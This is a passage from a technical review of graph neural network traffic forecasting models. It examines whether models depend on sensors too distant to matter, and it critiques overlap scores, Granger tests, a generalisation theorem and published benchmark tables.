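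If STGCN ran on the road graph that Sun and colleagues define for their own model, a sensor more than four detectors away could affect a five-minute forecast only through a side route such as normalisation over all sensors. Without such a route, a high score for that sensor would be an error of the explanation method. But the researchers followed the original settings for the models they compared with their own, so STGCN may have used a distance-based graph, whose edges can skip detectors and reach further. It is unclear from the two papers which graph STGCN used for the map. Anyone with the trained model could test whether the weekend sensors affect the forecast at all by making a large change to their readings.

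According to the appendix, the model learned from four hours of data a day on twelve consecutive weekdays, which gives 576 readings per sensor, or about 119,000 for a network of 207 sensors. STGCN has 458,865 adjustable parameters on the Los Angeles data, according to the workshop paper. With so few readings for so many parameters, models trained from different seeds may well rely on different sensors, so a map from one training run may reflect a peculiarity of that run.

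In their accuracy tests, Sun and colleagues trained on one four-hour period and tested on every hour of the weekend. If the weekend forecast behind the map was for a different time of day than the training data, the change could be due to the hour rather than the weekend. A proper comparison would use the same hours on weekdays and weekends, and weekdays that the model had not seen in training.

The finding could still be right despite these objections. A model trained on a narrow sample of weekdays could easily learn links between distant sensors that follow the same routine. But one map is not enough evidence that this happens regularly, or even that it happened in this case. Repeating the test properly would take little computing time. The workshop paper reports a training time of 0.56 seconds per pass through the Los Angeles data on two graphics cards, so training 20 models for 200 passes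 each would take about 40 minutes. The remaining work is to compute road distances and score the forecasts.

### Overlap with the road map

Several papers use a simpler check on what a model has learned. They count how many of the strongest links in a learned graph or attention map are also links in the road map, reasoning that a model whose strongest links follow the roads is behaving in a physically plausible way. Two papers from 2026 show how much this number depends on how it is defined.

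He, Li and Ma (2026), in *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction*, trained a model in two stages. The first stage learns a fixed graph of directed dependencies between sensors, and the second uses that graph to guide attention weights that change with the traffic. Their "structural-physical consistency" measures how much the learned graph overlaps with the road map, and a second score does the same for the attention weights. When the strongest 30 percent of sensor pairs are selected on the Bay Area data, the graph scores 0.88 and the attention weights score 0.85.

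The paper defines these two scores only in words, and the obvious reading cannot be right. With 325 sensors there are 105,300 ordered pairs, so the strongest 30 percent are about 31,600 pairs. The road map has only 2,369 links, so even if all of them were selected, they would make up 7.5 percent of the selected pairs, far below 88 percent.

The score is probably the share of road links that appear in the selection. If so, a random selection of 30 percent of pairs would score 0.30, so 0.88 is well above chance. But the selection that scored 0.88 would also contain more than 29,000 pairs with no road link, or 93 percent of the pairs selected. The score does not depend on whether the sensors in those pairs are two kilometres apart or at opposite ends of the bay.

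He and colleagues write that the learned graph matches the roads "without any geographic supervision". But the module that learns the graph contains a layer that averages features over neighbours on the road map. Training adjusts the learned graph through that layer, so its agreement with the road map is not independent evidence. A fair control would retrain the model with the road map scrambled in that layer, then compare the learned graph with the real map.

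To test accuracy, the researchers also replaced the learned graph with a random one of the same density and retrained the second stage. On the Bay Area data, the mean absolute error rose from 1.48 to 1.61 for the 15-minute forecast, but only from 2.38 to 2.39 for the hour-ahead forecast. So for the longer horizon, a graph with high overlap was hardly more useful than a random one.

The second paper, *PESD-TSF*, is about general time series. Wang, Jiao and Zhang (2026) compare attention weights with road links on PeMS04, a Californian dataset. Their top-5 matching rate is the number of links the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. They report a rate of 20.92 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for random links.

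The five links are presumably the strongest for each sensor, because five links in total could reach 20.92 percent only if the road map had fewer than 24 links. In that case, a sensor with two road links can score at most 2/5, or 40 percent, because at least three of its five strongest links are not road links. If only one of the two is among the five, the sensor scores 1/6, or 17 percent. A rate of 20.92 percent is therefore better than it looks, but it can't be compared with the 0.88 from the other paper.

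Wang and colleagues also found vertical stripes in the attention map, where a few sensors receive high weights from almost all the others. They interpret these sensors as traffic hubs and the stripes as long-range dependencies. A test of reachability would start with these links, since one sensor can hardly affect a whole region within minutes. But their model averages each sensor's features over time before it computes the weights, so a weight has no lag and the rule cannot be applied to it. The model's window is also too long for the test to exclude much. It covers 96 readings, or eight hours at five-minute steps, so almost any sensor in a regional network has some readings old enough for their effects to have arrived.

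Overlap scores also depend on which road map the researchers use. The Bay Area map in the paper by He and colleagues has about seven links per sensor, so many of those links must connect sensors that are not direct neighbours on the road. The map that Sun and colleagues used for most of the same sensors has only about one link per sensor. The same learned graph could score very differently on the two maps.

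Even with an agreed map and formula, measuring overlap with road links would count some sensors that can affect the target in time as mismatches, and some that cannot as matches. The model by He and colleagues receives 15 minutes of readings, and its shortest horizon is also 15 minutes. At the speeds used above, all three readings from a sensor 25 kilometres upstream can affect the target in time, but the sensor would count as a mismatch because it has no direct road link to the target. A neighbouring detector 10 kilometres downstream would count as a match because it has a road link, although none of its readings can affect the target in time.

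Even a model that passes messages only along real road links can depend on sensors too far away to matter, because several rounds of message passing can carry information further than any vehicle drives in five minutes.

The four-sensor example shows that an overlap score can miss a large change in the violation share. Suppose the road map links the target to the sensor 3 kilometres upstream and the one 1 kilometre downstream. On the weekday, the two highest scores apart from the target's own are 0.25 for the upstream sensor and 0.15 for the distant one. On the weekend, the same two sensors rank highest, but in the opposite order. One of the two is a road neighbour, so the overlap is 50 percent on both days, while the violation share rises from 0.09 on the weekday to 0.40 on the weekend.

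Overlap takes almost no computation and is still useful for sorting links. Strong links that are missing from the road map are natural candidates for the full test, as long as the analyst also checks the long links that appear on the map.

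## Deciding whether a distant dependence is a fault

A high violation share shows that a model relies on readings whose effects could not have reached the target in time. The main objection to calling this a fault is that the laws of traffic flow limit influence, while a forecast needs only information. Sensor B influences target A if changing the traffic at B would change the traffic at A. B carries information about A if knowing B's reading makes the forecast for A more accurate. When a common cause such as the weather affects traffic at both, B can carry information about A without influencing it.

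Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a notation for the difference. Let $y$ be the speed at A at the time being forecast and $x_B$ a reading at B that is too recent to affect it. Then

$$p(y \mid do(x_B)) = p(y), \qquad \text{but possibly} \qquad p(y \mid x_B) \ne p(y)$$

$do(x_B)$ means that someone sets the traffic at B to the level $x_B$, for example by closing a lane. Without the "do", someone only observes that level. The reachability rule implies the equation on the left but does not determine whether the one on the right holds.

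### Two corridors 40 kilometres apart

Suppose A and B lie on two commuter corridors 40 kilometres apart. At 105 km/h the drive takes 23 minutes, so the traffic in B's latest reading cannot affect A within five minutes. But both corridors fill at the same hour, and both are slower than usual on mornings when more people drive, for example because of rain.

The following numbers are made up. Each speed is a deviation from the usual speed at that time of day, so the clock is already accounted for. Regional demand shifts both corridors by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h from morning to morning. Local events add an independent deviation to every reading, also with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. If only A's latest reading $x_A$ is available, the best forecast is half of it. With both readings, it is

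$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{3}x_A + \tfrac{1}{3}x_B$$

Adding B lowers the root-mean-square error by about 6 percent, from 6.1 to 5.8 km/h. The two readings have equal weight, so the violation share is 50 percent, even though this is the best possible forecast from them. A high violation share therefore does not by itself show that a model is faulty.

### Gains from distant links

The usual argument for learned graphs is that they find dependencies the road map omits. Bahi notes that the same technique can learn links among any correlated series, so it can link two places even if no traffic moves between them.

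Several studies find that models become less accurate without such links. *Bayesian Graph Convolutional Network for Traffic Prediction* (2021) reports that the error rises "a lot" without its learned links, although accuracy also drops without the fixed ones. *Forecast Network-Wide Traffic States for Multiple Steps Ahead* (2020) adds links that change with current traffic patterns, and the version with these links is the most accurate on both datasets. On the Los Angeles data, the links are stronger between sensors whose readings are more similar over time, as one would expect from a common cause.

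Other studies give enough numbers to judge the size of the gain:

- Zhang (2026), in *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting*, links sensors whose readings often rise or fall past a halfway mark at about the same time. The comparison model uses road connections instead.
- thor Straten, Wölker and colleagues (2026), in *General Semantic Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting*, use Wikidata, a public database, to find places of interest near 716 freeway sensors in San Diego. They link sensors with similar surroundings, so two office districts can have a strong link however far apart they are.
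- Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Nodes Improve Long-Term Traffic Prediction*, add artificial nodes to STGCN. Each has links to every sensor and can pass information across the whole San Diego network without many rounds of message passing.
- He, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *STGC-GNNs*, link Los Angeles sensors if one sensor's past readings help predict the other's future ones.

| Distant links | Forecast | Error without | Error with | Change |
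|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous rises and falls (Zhang) | 15 min | 2.74 | 2.73 | −0.4% |
| Simultaneous rises and falls (Zhang) | 60 min | 3.64 | 3.52 | −3.3% |
| Similar surroundings, best setting for STGCN (thor Straten and colleagues) | overall | 20.91 | 19.30 | −7.7% |
| Ten virtual nodes (Cao and colleagues) | 75–100 min | 45.15 | 42.32 | −6.3% |
| Predictive links, STGCN (He and colleagues) | 15 min | 3.07 | 3.09 | +0.7% |
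| Predictive links, STGCN (He and colleagues) | 60 min | 4.62 | 4.46 | −3.5% |

The virtual-node errors are root-mean-square errors and the others are mean absolute errors, so only the percentages are comparable, and only roughly.

In the studies that report results by forecast horizon, long-range links clearly improve only the longer forecasts, for which the reachability rule excludes few upstream readings. He et al. calculate that traffic can travel between most pairs of Los Angeles sensors within 30 minutes, and between the farthest pair within 45. A 75-minute forecast, with the five-minute correction for averaging, allows 80 minutes for an effect to arrive, so the upstream limit at 105 km/h is 140 km. At 15 minutes, when the rule excludes many more readings, one type of link barely reduces the error and the other slightly increases it. These results support using long-range links, but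 they are weak evidence that physically impossible inputs help.

The virtual-node result is also less certain than it looks. Cao and colleagues tried one, two, five, ten and twenty virtual nodes, and only the models with two and ten beat the distance-based graph at 75–100 minutes; the others did worse. They report a single value for each setting, so part of the gain may be due to chance. When they dropped the distances and let the model learn all of its links, its error was higher than the baseline's for every number of virtual nodes.

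### Results with random links and no graph

If a model needs information from particular distant places, links to random sensors should work much worse. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Graph-Free Learning in Graph-Structured Data*, using four models and two Californian flow datasets. They replaced each model's links with random weights, or with equal weights for all sensors, and report that the error changed by less than 3 percent. They then removed all links between sensors. The table gives the mean absolute errors on one of the datasets, PeMSD4.

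| Model | Original links | No links between sensors |
|---|---|---|
| STFGNN | 20.29 | 23.79 |
| AGCRN | 19.74 | 23.48 |
| ASTGNN | 18.93 | 22.54 |
| STGCN | 21.34 | 21.67 |
| STGCN without normalisation across sensors | 31.02 | 36.98 |

For the first three models, the error rises by 17 to 19 percent, so they need information from other sensors. STGCN's error hardly changes because the code Wang and colleagues used normalises over all sensors together, which mixes their readings even without links.

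The error of 36.98 in the last row is far above that of the other models without links, so missing information cannot fully explain it. Removing the normalisation probably also made the network harder to train. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take this row as further proof that mixing information between sensors is essential.

Equal weights give each sensor the regional average. They work about as well as carefully chosen links, which suggests that these models use other sensors mainly to estimate how busy the region is. This fits the common-cause explanation, but it also means that few individual distant sensors are indispensable.

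Random links also do well elsewhere. *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series* (2022) calls them "often competitive" on two traffic datasets. In two of its comparisons they beat the supplied graph, with errors of 3.517 against 3.556 and 1.897 against 1.993. In the San Diego study, replacing the road links with random ones improved four of six models. For one of them, D2STGNN, random links cut the error by 13.2 percent and links based on similar surroundings cut it by 13.2 to 15.2 percent, so the similarity accounts for at most a small part of the gain. Thor Straten and colleagues did not try adding random links to the road links, so some of the 7.7 percent gain for STGCN may come from having a second set of links.

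A model without a graph network can also match the best graph models. SimST, which Liu and colleagues propose, receives a sensor's own history, its neighbours' readings and 20 learned numbers that describe the sensor. Its best version has a mean absolute error of 20.14 on the PeMSD7 flow data, where the best rival has 20.53, and 3.11 on the Los Angeles speeds, where the best rival has 3.06. To do this well, it needs training batches that mix samples from individual sensors and times instead of snapshots of the whole network.

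SimST can still learn that distant places are alike. The list of numbers it learns for one Los Angeles freeway junction resembles the lists for two distant junctions with similar traffic. But the lists are fixed after training, and the model forecasts traffic at each junction without live readings from the other two, so a crash at one cannot directly change the forecast at another.

On PeMSD4, accuracy fell only a little when Liu and colleagues also removed the neighbours' readings, although three of the models in the table lost a lot of accuracy without links. Part of the difference may come from whether the models were given the time of day. Liu and colleagues describe it as a usual input, while Wang and colleagues list only one feature for the same data. A model that isn't given the time can estimate the hour from the regional average. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it would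 be easy to test by supplying the time of day.

### How incidents and holidays break the link

Information from a common cause is useful only while that cause dominates both places. If a crash near B cuts the speed there by 50 km/h, the two-corridor formula lowers the forecast for A by 17 km/h, although traffic at A has not changed. A holiday can also make the forecast wrong. If A leads to offices and B to a beach, both are slow on working mornings, but on a warm public holiday A is empty and B is jammed, so the formula wrongly forecasts slow traffic at A.

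Relations between nearby sensors also change, for example when a queue forms between them. But a crash just upstream affects the target, so it makes sense for a model to respond to it.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. On ordinary mornings, using B lowers the mean squared error by 4.2, from 37.5 to 33.3. On crash mornings, it raises the error by 274. If crashes there affect fewer than about one forecast in 67, using B still lowers the average error, so a comparison of averages would favour the model that fails during crashes.

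A neural network doesn't have to behave like this formula. With enough crashes in its training data, it can learn to ignore an extreme reading at B when A's readings are normal. A distant dependence is therefore not enough to establish a fault, and an analyst has to test how the trained model responds to such a reading.

### Three tests

A model may depend on distant sensors because their readings stand in for something it was not given, such as the weather. Retraining it on several seeds, with the time of day, day of the week, weather and an event calendar as inputs, tests this explanation. If the distant readings' effect on the forecast, measured in km/h, falls sharply after retraining, they were mainly a substitute for the new inputs.

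A small fall does not rule out a common cause. In the two-corridor example, an exact measure of regional demand would reduce B's weight from 0.33 to zero, but a weather record that explained half of the variation in demand would reduce it only to 0.25. The new inputs must also have been available when the model made the forecast, so they can include a weather forecast but not the weather recorded afterwards.

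One test is to replace the readings from all the sensors too far away to matter at once, using a block of readings from another day. The block should have the same weekday, hour and weather but noticeably different readings at those sensors. If neither the forecast nor its error changes much, the model probably uses the distant sensors only as an indicator of the usual traffic for those conditions.

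If replacing a distant sensor's reading with one from another day changes the forecast a lot, the model is reacting to conditions at that place on that particular day. In the two-corridor formula, replacing B's reading with one from another ordinary morning typically moves the forecast by 3.3 km/h and raises the root-mean-square error from 5.8 to 6.7 km/h. B's current reading therefore makes the forecast more accurate on ordinary mornings, but this test doesn't show what happens during a crash.

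If a forecast for A depends on a distant sensor B, crashes or closures near B can help show whether that dependence is a fault. The useful incidents are those during which traffic stayed normal at A and at the sensors that can affect it, excluding any in which message signs or navigation apps may have sent drivers to or from A's road. For each incident, an evaluator can make a second forecast after replacing B's readings with ordinary ones, then compare both forecasts with the speed measured at A. If B's real readings repeatedly make the forecast worse, the dependence is fragile.

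When the records contain too few such incidents, the analyst can copy the readings from a real crash into B's data on an ordinary day. The copy should include the sensors around B that the crash would have affected, as long as they are also too far away to affect A in time. Since the crash could not have changed traffic at A by then, a large change in A's forecast is unjustified. This test is less realistic because the copied crash may not fit the rest of that day's traffic.

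### What Granger causality adds

A Granger causality test checks whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. It fits two linear regressions to the distant series $x$ and the target series $y$, with $m$ past readings of each:

$$y_{t+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\alpha_j\, y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

$$y_{t+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} b_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} a_j\, x_{t-j} + \varepsilon'_{t+1}$$

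Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of squared errors of the two regressions. The second can never fit worse on the data used to estimate it, so the test has to compare the improvement with what chance would produce. With $T$ time steps, the usual statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/m}{R_2/(T - 2m)}$$

If $F$ is large enough, statisticians say $x$ Granger-causes $y$. The test is more informative than a plain correlation because it accounts for the target's own history and has a direction. It also needs no trained network, so it can show whether a distant sensor contains extra information a model could use.

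The Granger causality test does not establish influence, despite its name. In the two-corridor example, B's reading improves the forecast for A, so B Granger-causes A. By symmetry, A also Granger-causes B, although no vehicle or queue gets from one to the other in time. A common cause can even make influence appear to run from one sensor to the other. If the morning peak regularly starts ten minutes earlier at B, B's past will predict A better than A's past predicts B.

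In large datasets, even a tiny improvement in prediction can also be statistically significant. The Los Angeles data have 34,272 time steps. With twelve lags and independent errors, reducing the squared error by only 0.1 percent gives $F = 2.9$, which is significant at the 0.1 percent level. Testing all 42,642 ordered pairs of sensors at the 5 percent level would produce about 2,100 positive results even if no sensor helped predict any other.

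He and colleagues make the test more physically realistic by first shifting the distant sensor's series by the travel time, which they calculate from road distance and the average speed at that sensor. They treat the resulting links as a stable causal relationship in how traffic spreads. But their regressions do not include the time of day or the weather, so a common cause could produce the same links. They also assume that effects move at the speed of traffic, which is wrong for a queue growing upstream.

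The Granger test selects useful sensors, since STGCN was more accurate at 45 and 60 minutes with the Granger links than with random links of the same density. The largest gain over the distance-based graph came at 45 minutes, where the error fell from 4.69 to 4.10. This may overstate the benefit, because the distance-based model's error was lower at 60 minutes (4.62) than at 45, and error normally grows as forecasts reach further ahead.

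The most useful version of the test for judging a distant dependence includes only the unreachable readings of $x$. If the limit is right, vehicles and queues cannot produce a positive result, so it points to a common cause, a faster information channel or a data error. Adding the weather and the calendar to both regressions shows whether they account for the result, although an unmeasured cause can still remain.

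### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proxy | The dependence falls when the model receives the common cause directly, and forecasts stay sound when incidents affect only the distant place | Keep the readings or replace them with the direct input |
| Fragile shortcut | Incidents at the distant place move the forecast wrongly | Remove or limit the readings and retrain |
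| Data error | A sensor has the wrong location or time stamp, or a reading contains later data | Correct the data, retrain and repeat the test |
| Wrong reachability limit | A faster route or channel exists, and effects arrive sooner than the limit allows | Correct the limit and recompute the violation share |

Data errors and wrong limits are the easiest to check, so an analyst should rule them out first. Suppose a sensor stands next to the target but the records place it 40 kilometres away. Its readings will follow the target's even during small local incidents, a pattern that a common cause such as the weather would not produce. Maintenance records or a photograph of the site can confirm the location.

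Future values can leak into the inputs when software fills gaps. Suppose B reads 90 km/h at 7:55 and 30 km/h at 8:05, and the 8:00 reading is missing. Linear interpolation fills in 60 km/h, so the input to a forecast made at 8:00 includes part of a slowdown that no detector had yet recorded. Wang and colleagues risk this leak by using linear interpolation, but they do not report whether it affected their results. According to Zhang, 8.1 percent of the Los Angeles readings are missing but only 0.003 percent of the Bay Area ones, so the choice of gap-filling method matters much more in Los Angeles. To test for a leak, the analyst can fill gaps from earlier readings only, retrain the model and see whether the dependence or the accuracy falls.

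A distance limit can be wrong because the distance table is incomplete. He and colleagues found that the Los Angeles dataset lacks distances even between some sensors that are very close, so they calculated shortest paths from the distances it contains. If a direct connection is missing, the calculated path may be longer than the real road, and the limit can then exclude readings that could affect the target. A complete road map can reveal this error. Incidents provide a second check, since a real effect should appear in the target's readings after a consistent delay, not only in the forecast.

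If the data and the limit are sound, the analyst can use the incident test to tell a harmless proxy from a fragile shortcut, by comparing the forecast's mistaken change during an incident with the model's usual error. In the two-corridor example, a crash at B moves the forecast by 17 km/h, almost three times the usual error of 5.8 km/h, so B is a fragile shortcut even though it helps on ordinary mornings. Without real or copied incidents, the analyst cannot conclude that a dependence is harmless, because ordinary days don't show how the forecast behaves when the two places differ.

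Capping B's deviation at 15 km/h in either direction is an alternative to complete removal. The cap would leave about 97 percent of B's ordinary readings unchanged, but a crash at B could then move the forecast for A by no more than 5 km/h.

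## Whether impossible dependence predicts failure under new conditions

The incident test checks one dependence at a time. An operator choosing between two models could compare them more quickly if a higher violation share predicted a greater loss of accuracy when traffic changes. A theoretical argument supports this link, and some test results are consistent with it. But no published study seems to measure the link directly, and a simple calculation below suggests that it depends on what changes.

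### A fixed part and a shifting part

The theoretical argument comes from the 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues. They split the change in speed at a sensor over the next time step into two parts:

$$x(t+1) - x(t) = F(\text{near}) + G(\text{rest})$$

In this section, $F$ and $G$ stand for these two parts, not the forecasting function and the road graph. $F$ depends only on the latest readings at the sensor and its direct neighbours. $G$ depends on the latest readings at all other sensors and on every older reading. The idea is that $F$ describes how traffic moves along a road, which is the same on any day, while $G$ reflects demand, which varies. When conditions change, $G_s$ (the version in the training data) becomes $G_\tau$, and $F$ stays the same.

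A "full" model receives all the readings and learns $F + G_s$. A "local" model receives only the near ones and, according to the paper, learns $F$. To compare them, Sun and colleagues use a discrepancy measure. If $E_s(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ under training conditions and $E_\tau(h)$ its average error under new ones, then for a set $\mathcal{H}$ of well-trained models

$$\text{disc}(\mathcal{H}) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|E_s(h) - E_\tau(h)\bigr|$$

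This is the largest change in error that any model in the set can suffer. The argument needs two assumptions:

1. **Learnability.** Some full model reproduces $F + G_s$ without error, and some local model reproduces $F$ without error.
2. **Symmetry.** Under training conditions, $G_s$ is as likely to raise the speed by a given amount as to lower it by that amount.

Theorem 3 states that the discrepancy of the local models is at most that of the full models for any error measure that obeys the triangle inequality. This includes mean absolute error but not mean squared error.

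To prove this, suppose the right answer changes from $F + G_s$ to $F + G_\tau$. The distance from any fixed forecast to the right answer can then change by at most $|G_s - G_\tau|$, so no model's average error can change by more than the average of $|G_s - G_\tau|$. A perfect full model's average error rises from zero to exactly that average, which is the largest change possible.

The limit in this proof applies to every model, local or not, including one that always forecasts 60 mph and one that copies the speed at a sensor on the other side of the region. The theorem is correct, but we learn more from it about how much a perfect full model's performance can drop than about any merit of local models.

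### What the theorem does not promise

In a constructed case, $G$ is +2 or −2 mph in training, with equal probability. Under new conditions, $G$ is multiplied by $c$, which may be negative. The full model still forecasts with the old $G$, and the local model still omits it.

| $c$ | Full model's new error | Local model's new error | Full model's change | Local model's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
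| 1 (nothing changes) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (G disappears) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 (G changes sign) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The theorem holds in every row, because the local model's error never changes by more than the full model's. But the theorem limits only how much the error changes, not how large it is. If $G$ shrinks to three quarters of its size, both models' errors change by the same amount, but the full model's error is 0.5 mph and the local model's is 1.5 mph, so an operator would prefer the full model. In this example, the local model is more accurate only when less than half of the old pattern survives.

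A longer journal version, *On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks* (2024), gives traffic examples for the last two rows. When a model trained on the morning rush is tested at midnight, $G$ has almost vanished because demand no longer affects speed. A sensor two links away may be associated with rising speeds at the target in the morning and falling speeds in the evening, when drivers head elsewhere.

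The journal version also covers mean squared error, at the price of another assumption: the average of $G_s G_\tau$ must be zero or negative. In the constructed case this means that $c$ is at most 0. The assumption therefore leaves out every situation in which part of the old pattern survives. Where it does hold, and the local model really has learned $F$, a stronger conclusion follows, because the full model's squared error under new conditions is

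$$\mathbb{E}(G_s - G_\tau)^2 = \mathbb{E}G_s^2 + \mathbb{E}G_\tau^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}(G_sG_\tau) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}G_\tau^2$$

and the right-hand side is the local model's. So the local model does win if the old pattern has become useless or worse, which is hardly surprising.

### How well the assumptions fit traffic

It is doubtful that a local model learns $F$ when nearby and distant readings are correlated. According to the paper, training adds nothing to $F$ because a symmetric $G$ averages to zero, but $G$ can average to zero overall and still be predictable from the nearby readings. In the two-corridor example, A's reading gets a weight of one third when B's distant reading is available and one half when it isn't, because A's reading also carries information about B's. A model that receives only A's reading therefore still learns some of the shifting pattern.

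Sun and colleagues check the symmetry assumption by plotting the errors of their own local model, calculated as the real speed minus the forecast. The errors are roughly symmetric around zero. This is weak support because it assumes the model has learned $F$, and a model trained to minimise absolute error will have errors centred on zero whatever $G$ looks like.

The theory also assumes that the readings follow the same distribution in both conditions and that only what comes after them differs. Weekends break this assumption because many weekend readings have no close match in a weekday rush hour. A network may fail on those readings simply because it was trained on few similar ones.

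The bigger difficulty for the question of impossible dependence is that $F$ and $G$ do not separate readings that could affect the target in time from those that could not. $G$ contains many readings that could, such as a ten-minute-old reading from two detectors upstream, while $F$ can contain unreachable ones, such as the latest reading from a neighbouring detector 10 kilometres downstream. The theorem compares near with far and new with old, but has no separate term for unreachable readings. Even a perfect confirmation would therefore not show whether the unreachable part of $G$ does more damage than the rest.

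### RDGCN

To put the idea into practice, Sun and colleagues built RDGCN, the reaction-diffusion graph convolutional network. Its forecast for sensor $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i(t+1) = x_i + \sum_{j \in N_i^d} \rho_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + b_i^d + \tanh\Bigl(\sum_{j \in N_i^r} \sigma_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + b_i^r\Bigr)$$

where all speeds on the right are the latest readings. The first sum (diffusion) covers the neighbours linked in the direction of travel, and the second (reaction) those linked against it. Training adjusts the weights $\rho$ and $\sigma$ and the constants $b$. If a neighbour in the first sum is 30 mph slower than the target and has a weight of 0.1, it lowers the forecast by 3 mph. The tanh function keeps the whole reaction term between −1 and 1, so its effect in mph depends on how the speeds are scaled.

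The model has two weights for every road link and two constants for every sensor. The journal version's formula gives 880 parameters for Los Angeles, although the published count is 872.

Every model was trained on weekdays and tested on weekends, forecasting one step ahead. In the limited-data test, each training set covered four hours a day over twelve consecutive weekdays, and the models' starting weights came from meta-learning, a procedure that searches for weights that adapt quickly to little data. The other test used all available weekdays for training. The comparison models were STGCN and four other networks. The table shows mean absolute errors in mph.

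| Dataset | Training data | RDGCN | STGCN | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 12 weekdays | 2.39 ± 0.08 | 2.47 ± 0.11 | 2.41 ± 0.22 (MTGNN) |
| PEMS-BAY | 12 weekdays | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.19 | **0.77 ± 0.06** (STGNCDE) |
| Seattle-Loop | 12 weekdays | 2.16 ± 0.05 | 2.20 ± 0.08 | 2.20 ± 0.08 (STGCN) |
| METR-LA | all weekdays | 2.38 ± 0.13 | 2.57 ± 0.68 | **2.31 ± 0.43** (MTGODE) |
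| PEMS-BAY | all weekdays | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 1.38 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.02 (MTGODE) |
| Seattle-Loop | all weekdays | 2.18 ± 0.06 | 2.90 ± 0.10 | 2.81 ± 0.65 (MTGNN) |

RDGCN has the lowest error in four of the six comparisons. A rival beats it in the two rows with bold figures, where the original table also prints RDGCN's numbers in bold. RDGCN's lead over the best rival is 22 percent in the last row and between 1 and 6 percent in its other three wins. It is best in five of the six comparisons by root-mean-square error.

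The networks that beat it, STGNCDE and MTGODE, use differential equations learned from data, with no traffic theory. STGNCDE also learns its own graph, so its links need not follow the road map. If distant links regularly ruined forecasts under new conditions, STGNCDE should not have won on the Bay Area weekends.

RDGCN's small spreads are more impressive than its averages. The spreads cover different weekend hours and training periods, not repeated runs with new seeds, so they show that RDGCN did about equally well whichever four-hour window it was trained on. Some other models did much worse after training on one window than on another.

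Some of the competing models' numbers look wrong. For the Bay Area with all weekdays, MTGNN's mean absolute error and root-mean-square error are both listed as 1.85, GTS's are both 2.08, and STGCN's are 1.38 and 1.37. The two measures can be equal only if every error has the same size, and root-mean-square error can never be smaller than mean absolute error. Somebody probably copied root-mean-square values into the mean absolute error column, in which case STGCN's true mean absolute error in the fifth row is lower than 1.38.

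Excluding those three, nine of the remaining twelve rival results are worse with all weekdays than with only twelve weekdays. Learning the weekday pattern more thoroughly may have made the networks worse at weekends, as the theory would predict. But the two tests also differ in the meta-learning step, so the amount of data may not be the reason.

The theorem is about the discrepancy, which is the difference between weekday and weekend error. The published results contain only weekend errors, so the experiments never measure the discrepancy.

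### Other reasons why RDGCN might hold up

RDGCN differs from its rivals in much more than its use of near sensors.

RDGCN has only 872 parameters. STGCN has 458,865, over 500 times as many, and GTS has 38 million. A model as small as RDGCN can't memorise much of a weekday routine. Sun and colleagues attribute its robustness on small training sets to the smaller set of possible models, and its error hardly changed when they varied the training data from 20 percent of the weekdays to all of them.

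RDGCN receives one reading per sensor, while the models it is compared with receive twelve. A model can also learn a weekday pattern from the target sensor's earlier readings, for example that a certain rate of slowing at 7:30 means a jam at 7:35. Dropping those earlier readings could make a model more robust to new conditions even if it used distant sensors freely.

RDGCN begins with the current speed and adds a correction. If all neighbours have the same speed as the target, the forecast is the current speed plus a constant. Over five minutes this is usually a good forecast on any day of the week. The authors seem to have a similar explanation in mind, since they attribute the robustness to modelling relative changes in speed instead of absolute values. The comparison did not include a forecast that repeats the latest reading, which would have been the obvious check.

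The published ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't separate these explanations. Versions with only the diffusion term or only the reaction term did worse in at least one time period, which suggests that both directions along the road matter. *Network-wide Freeway Traffic Estimation Using Sparse Sensor Data* (2025) supports this. Its model, which fills in speeds at places without detectors, did far worse on the Los Angeles data when information could spread in only one direction, whichever it was. Neither result compares near sensors with distant ones.

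A more useful ablation would keep RDGCN's equation but replace its 233 road links in Los Angeles with 233 links between randomly chosen distant sensors. The altered model would have the same number of parameters and the same starting point, and would still use one reading per sensor. If it did as well at weekends as the original, locality could not explain the original's weekend performance. The opposite test would take a large network that uses twelve readings per sensor and mask everything except direct neighbours.

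### Evidence from other models with physical limits

The free-flow reachable matrix should offer a cleaner comparison, because a network can run with or without it. Cui and colleagues did not publish that comparison. They kept the matrix in place throughout and varied the number of links over which the graph step collects information and the strength of two penalties. They did compare their network with others on the Seattle loop data, and the results are given here as mean absolute errors in mph.

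| Model | Limit on the graph step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TGC-LSTM | reachable matrix and three links | 2.57 ± 0.10 |
| SGC+LSTM | none | 2.64 ± 0.12 |
| LSTM | no graph step | 2.70 ± 0.18 |
| LSGC+LSTM | three links | 3.16 ± 0.23 |

The model with the matrix beats the unrestricted one by 0.07 mph, which is less than either model's spread. The other restricted model is the worst of the four, behind even the LSTM that has no graph. Cui and colleagues attribute this to its small number of parameters, which is plausible, but then the number of parameters may also explain some of TGC-LSTM's lead. None of these models is actually limited to reachable inputs, because the LSTM's gates mix all sensors. The tests used ordinary data, so they show at most that the limit doesn't reduce accuracy when conditions stay the same.

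The study of English detectors, where a penalty nearly closed the gates to neighbouring sensors, has the same gap: it tested ordinary accuracy only.

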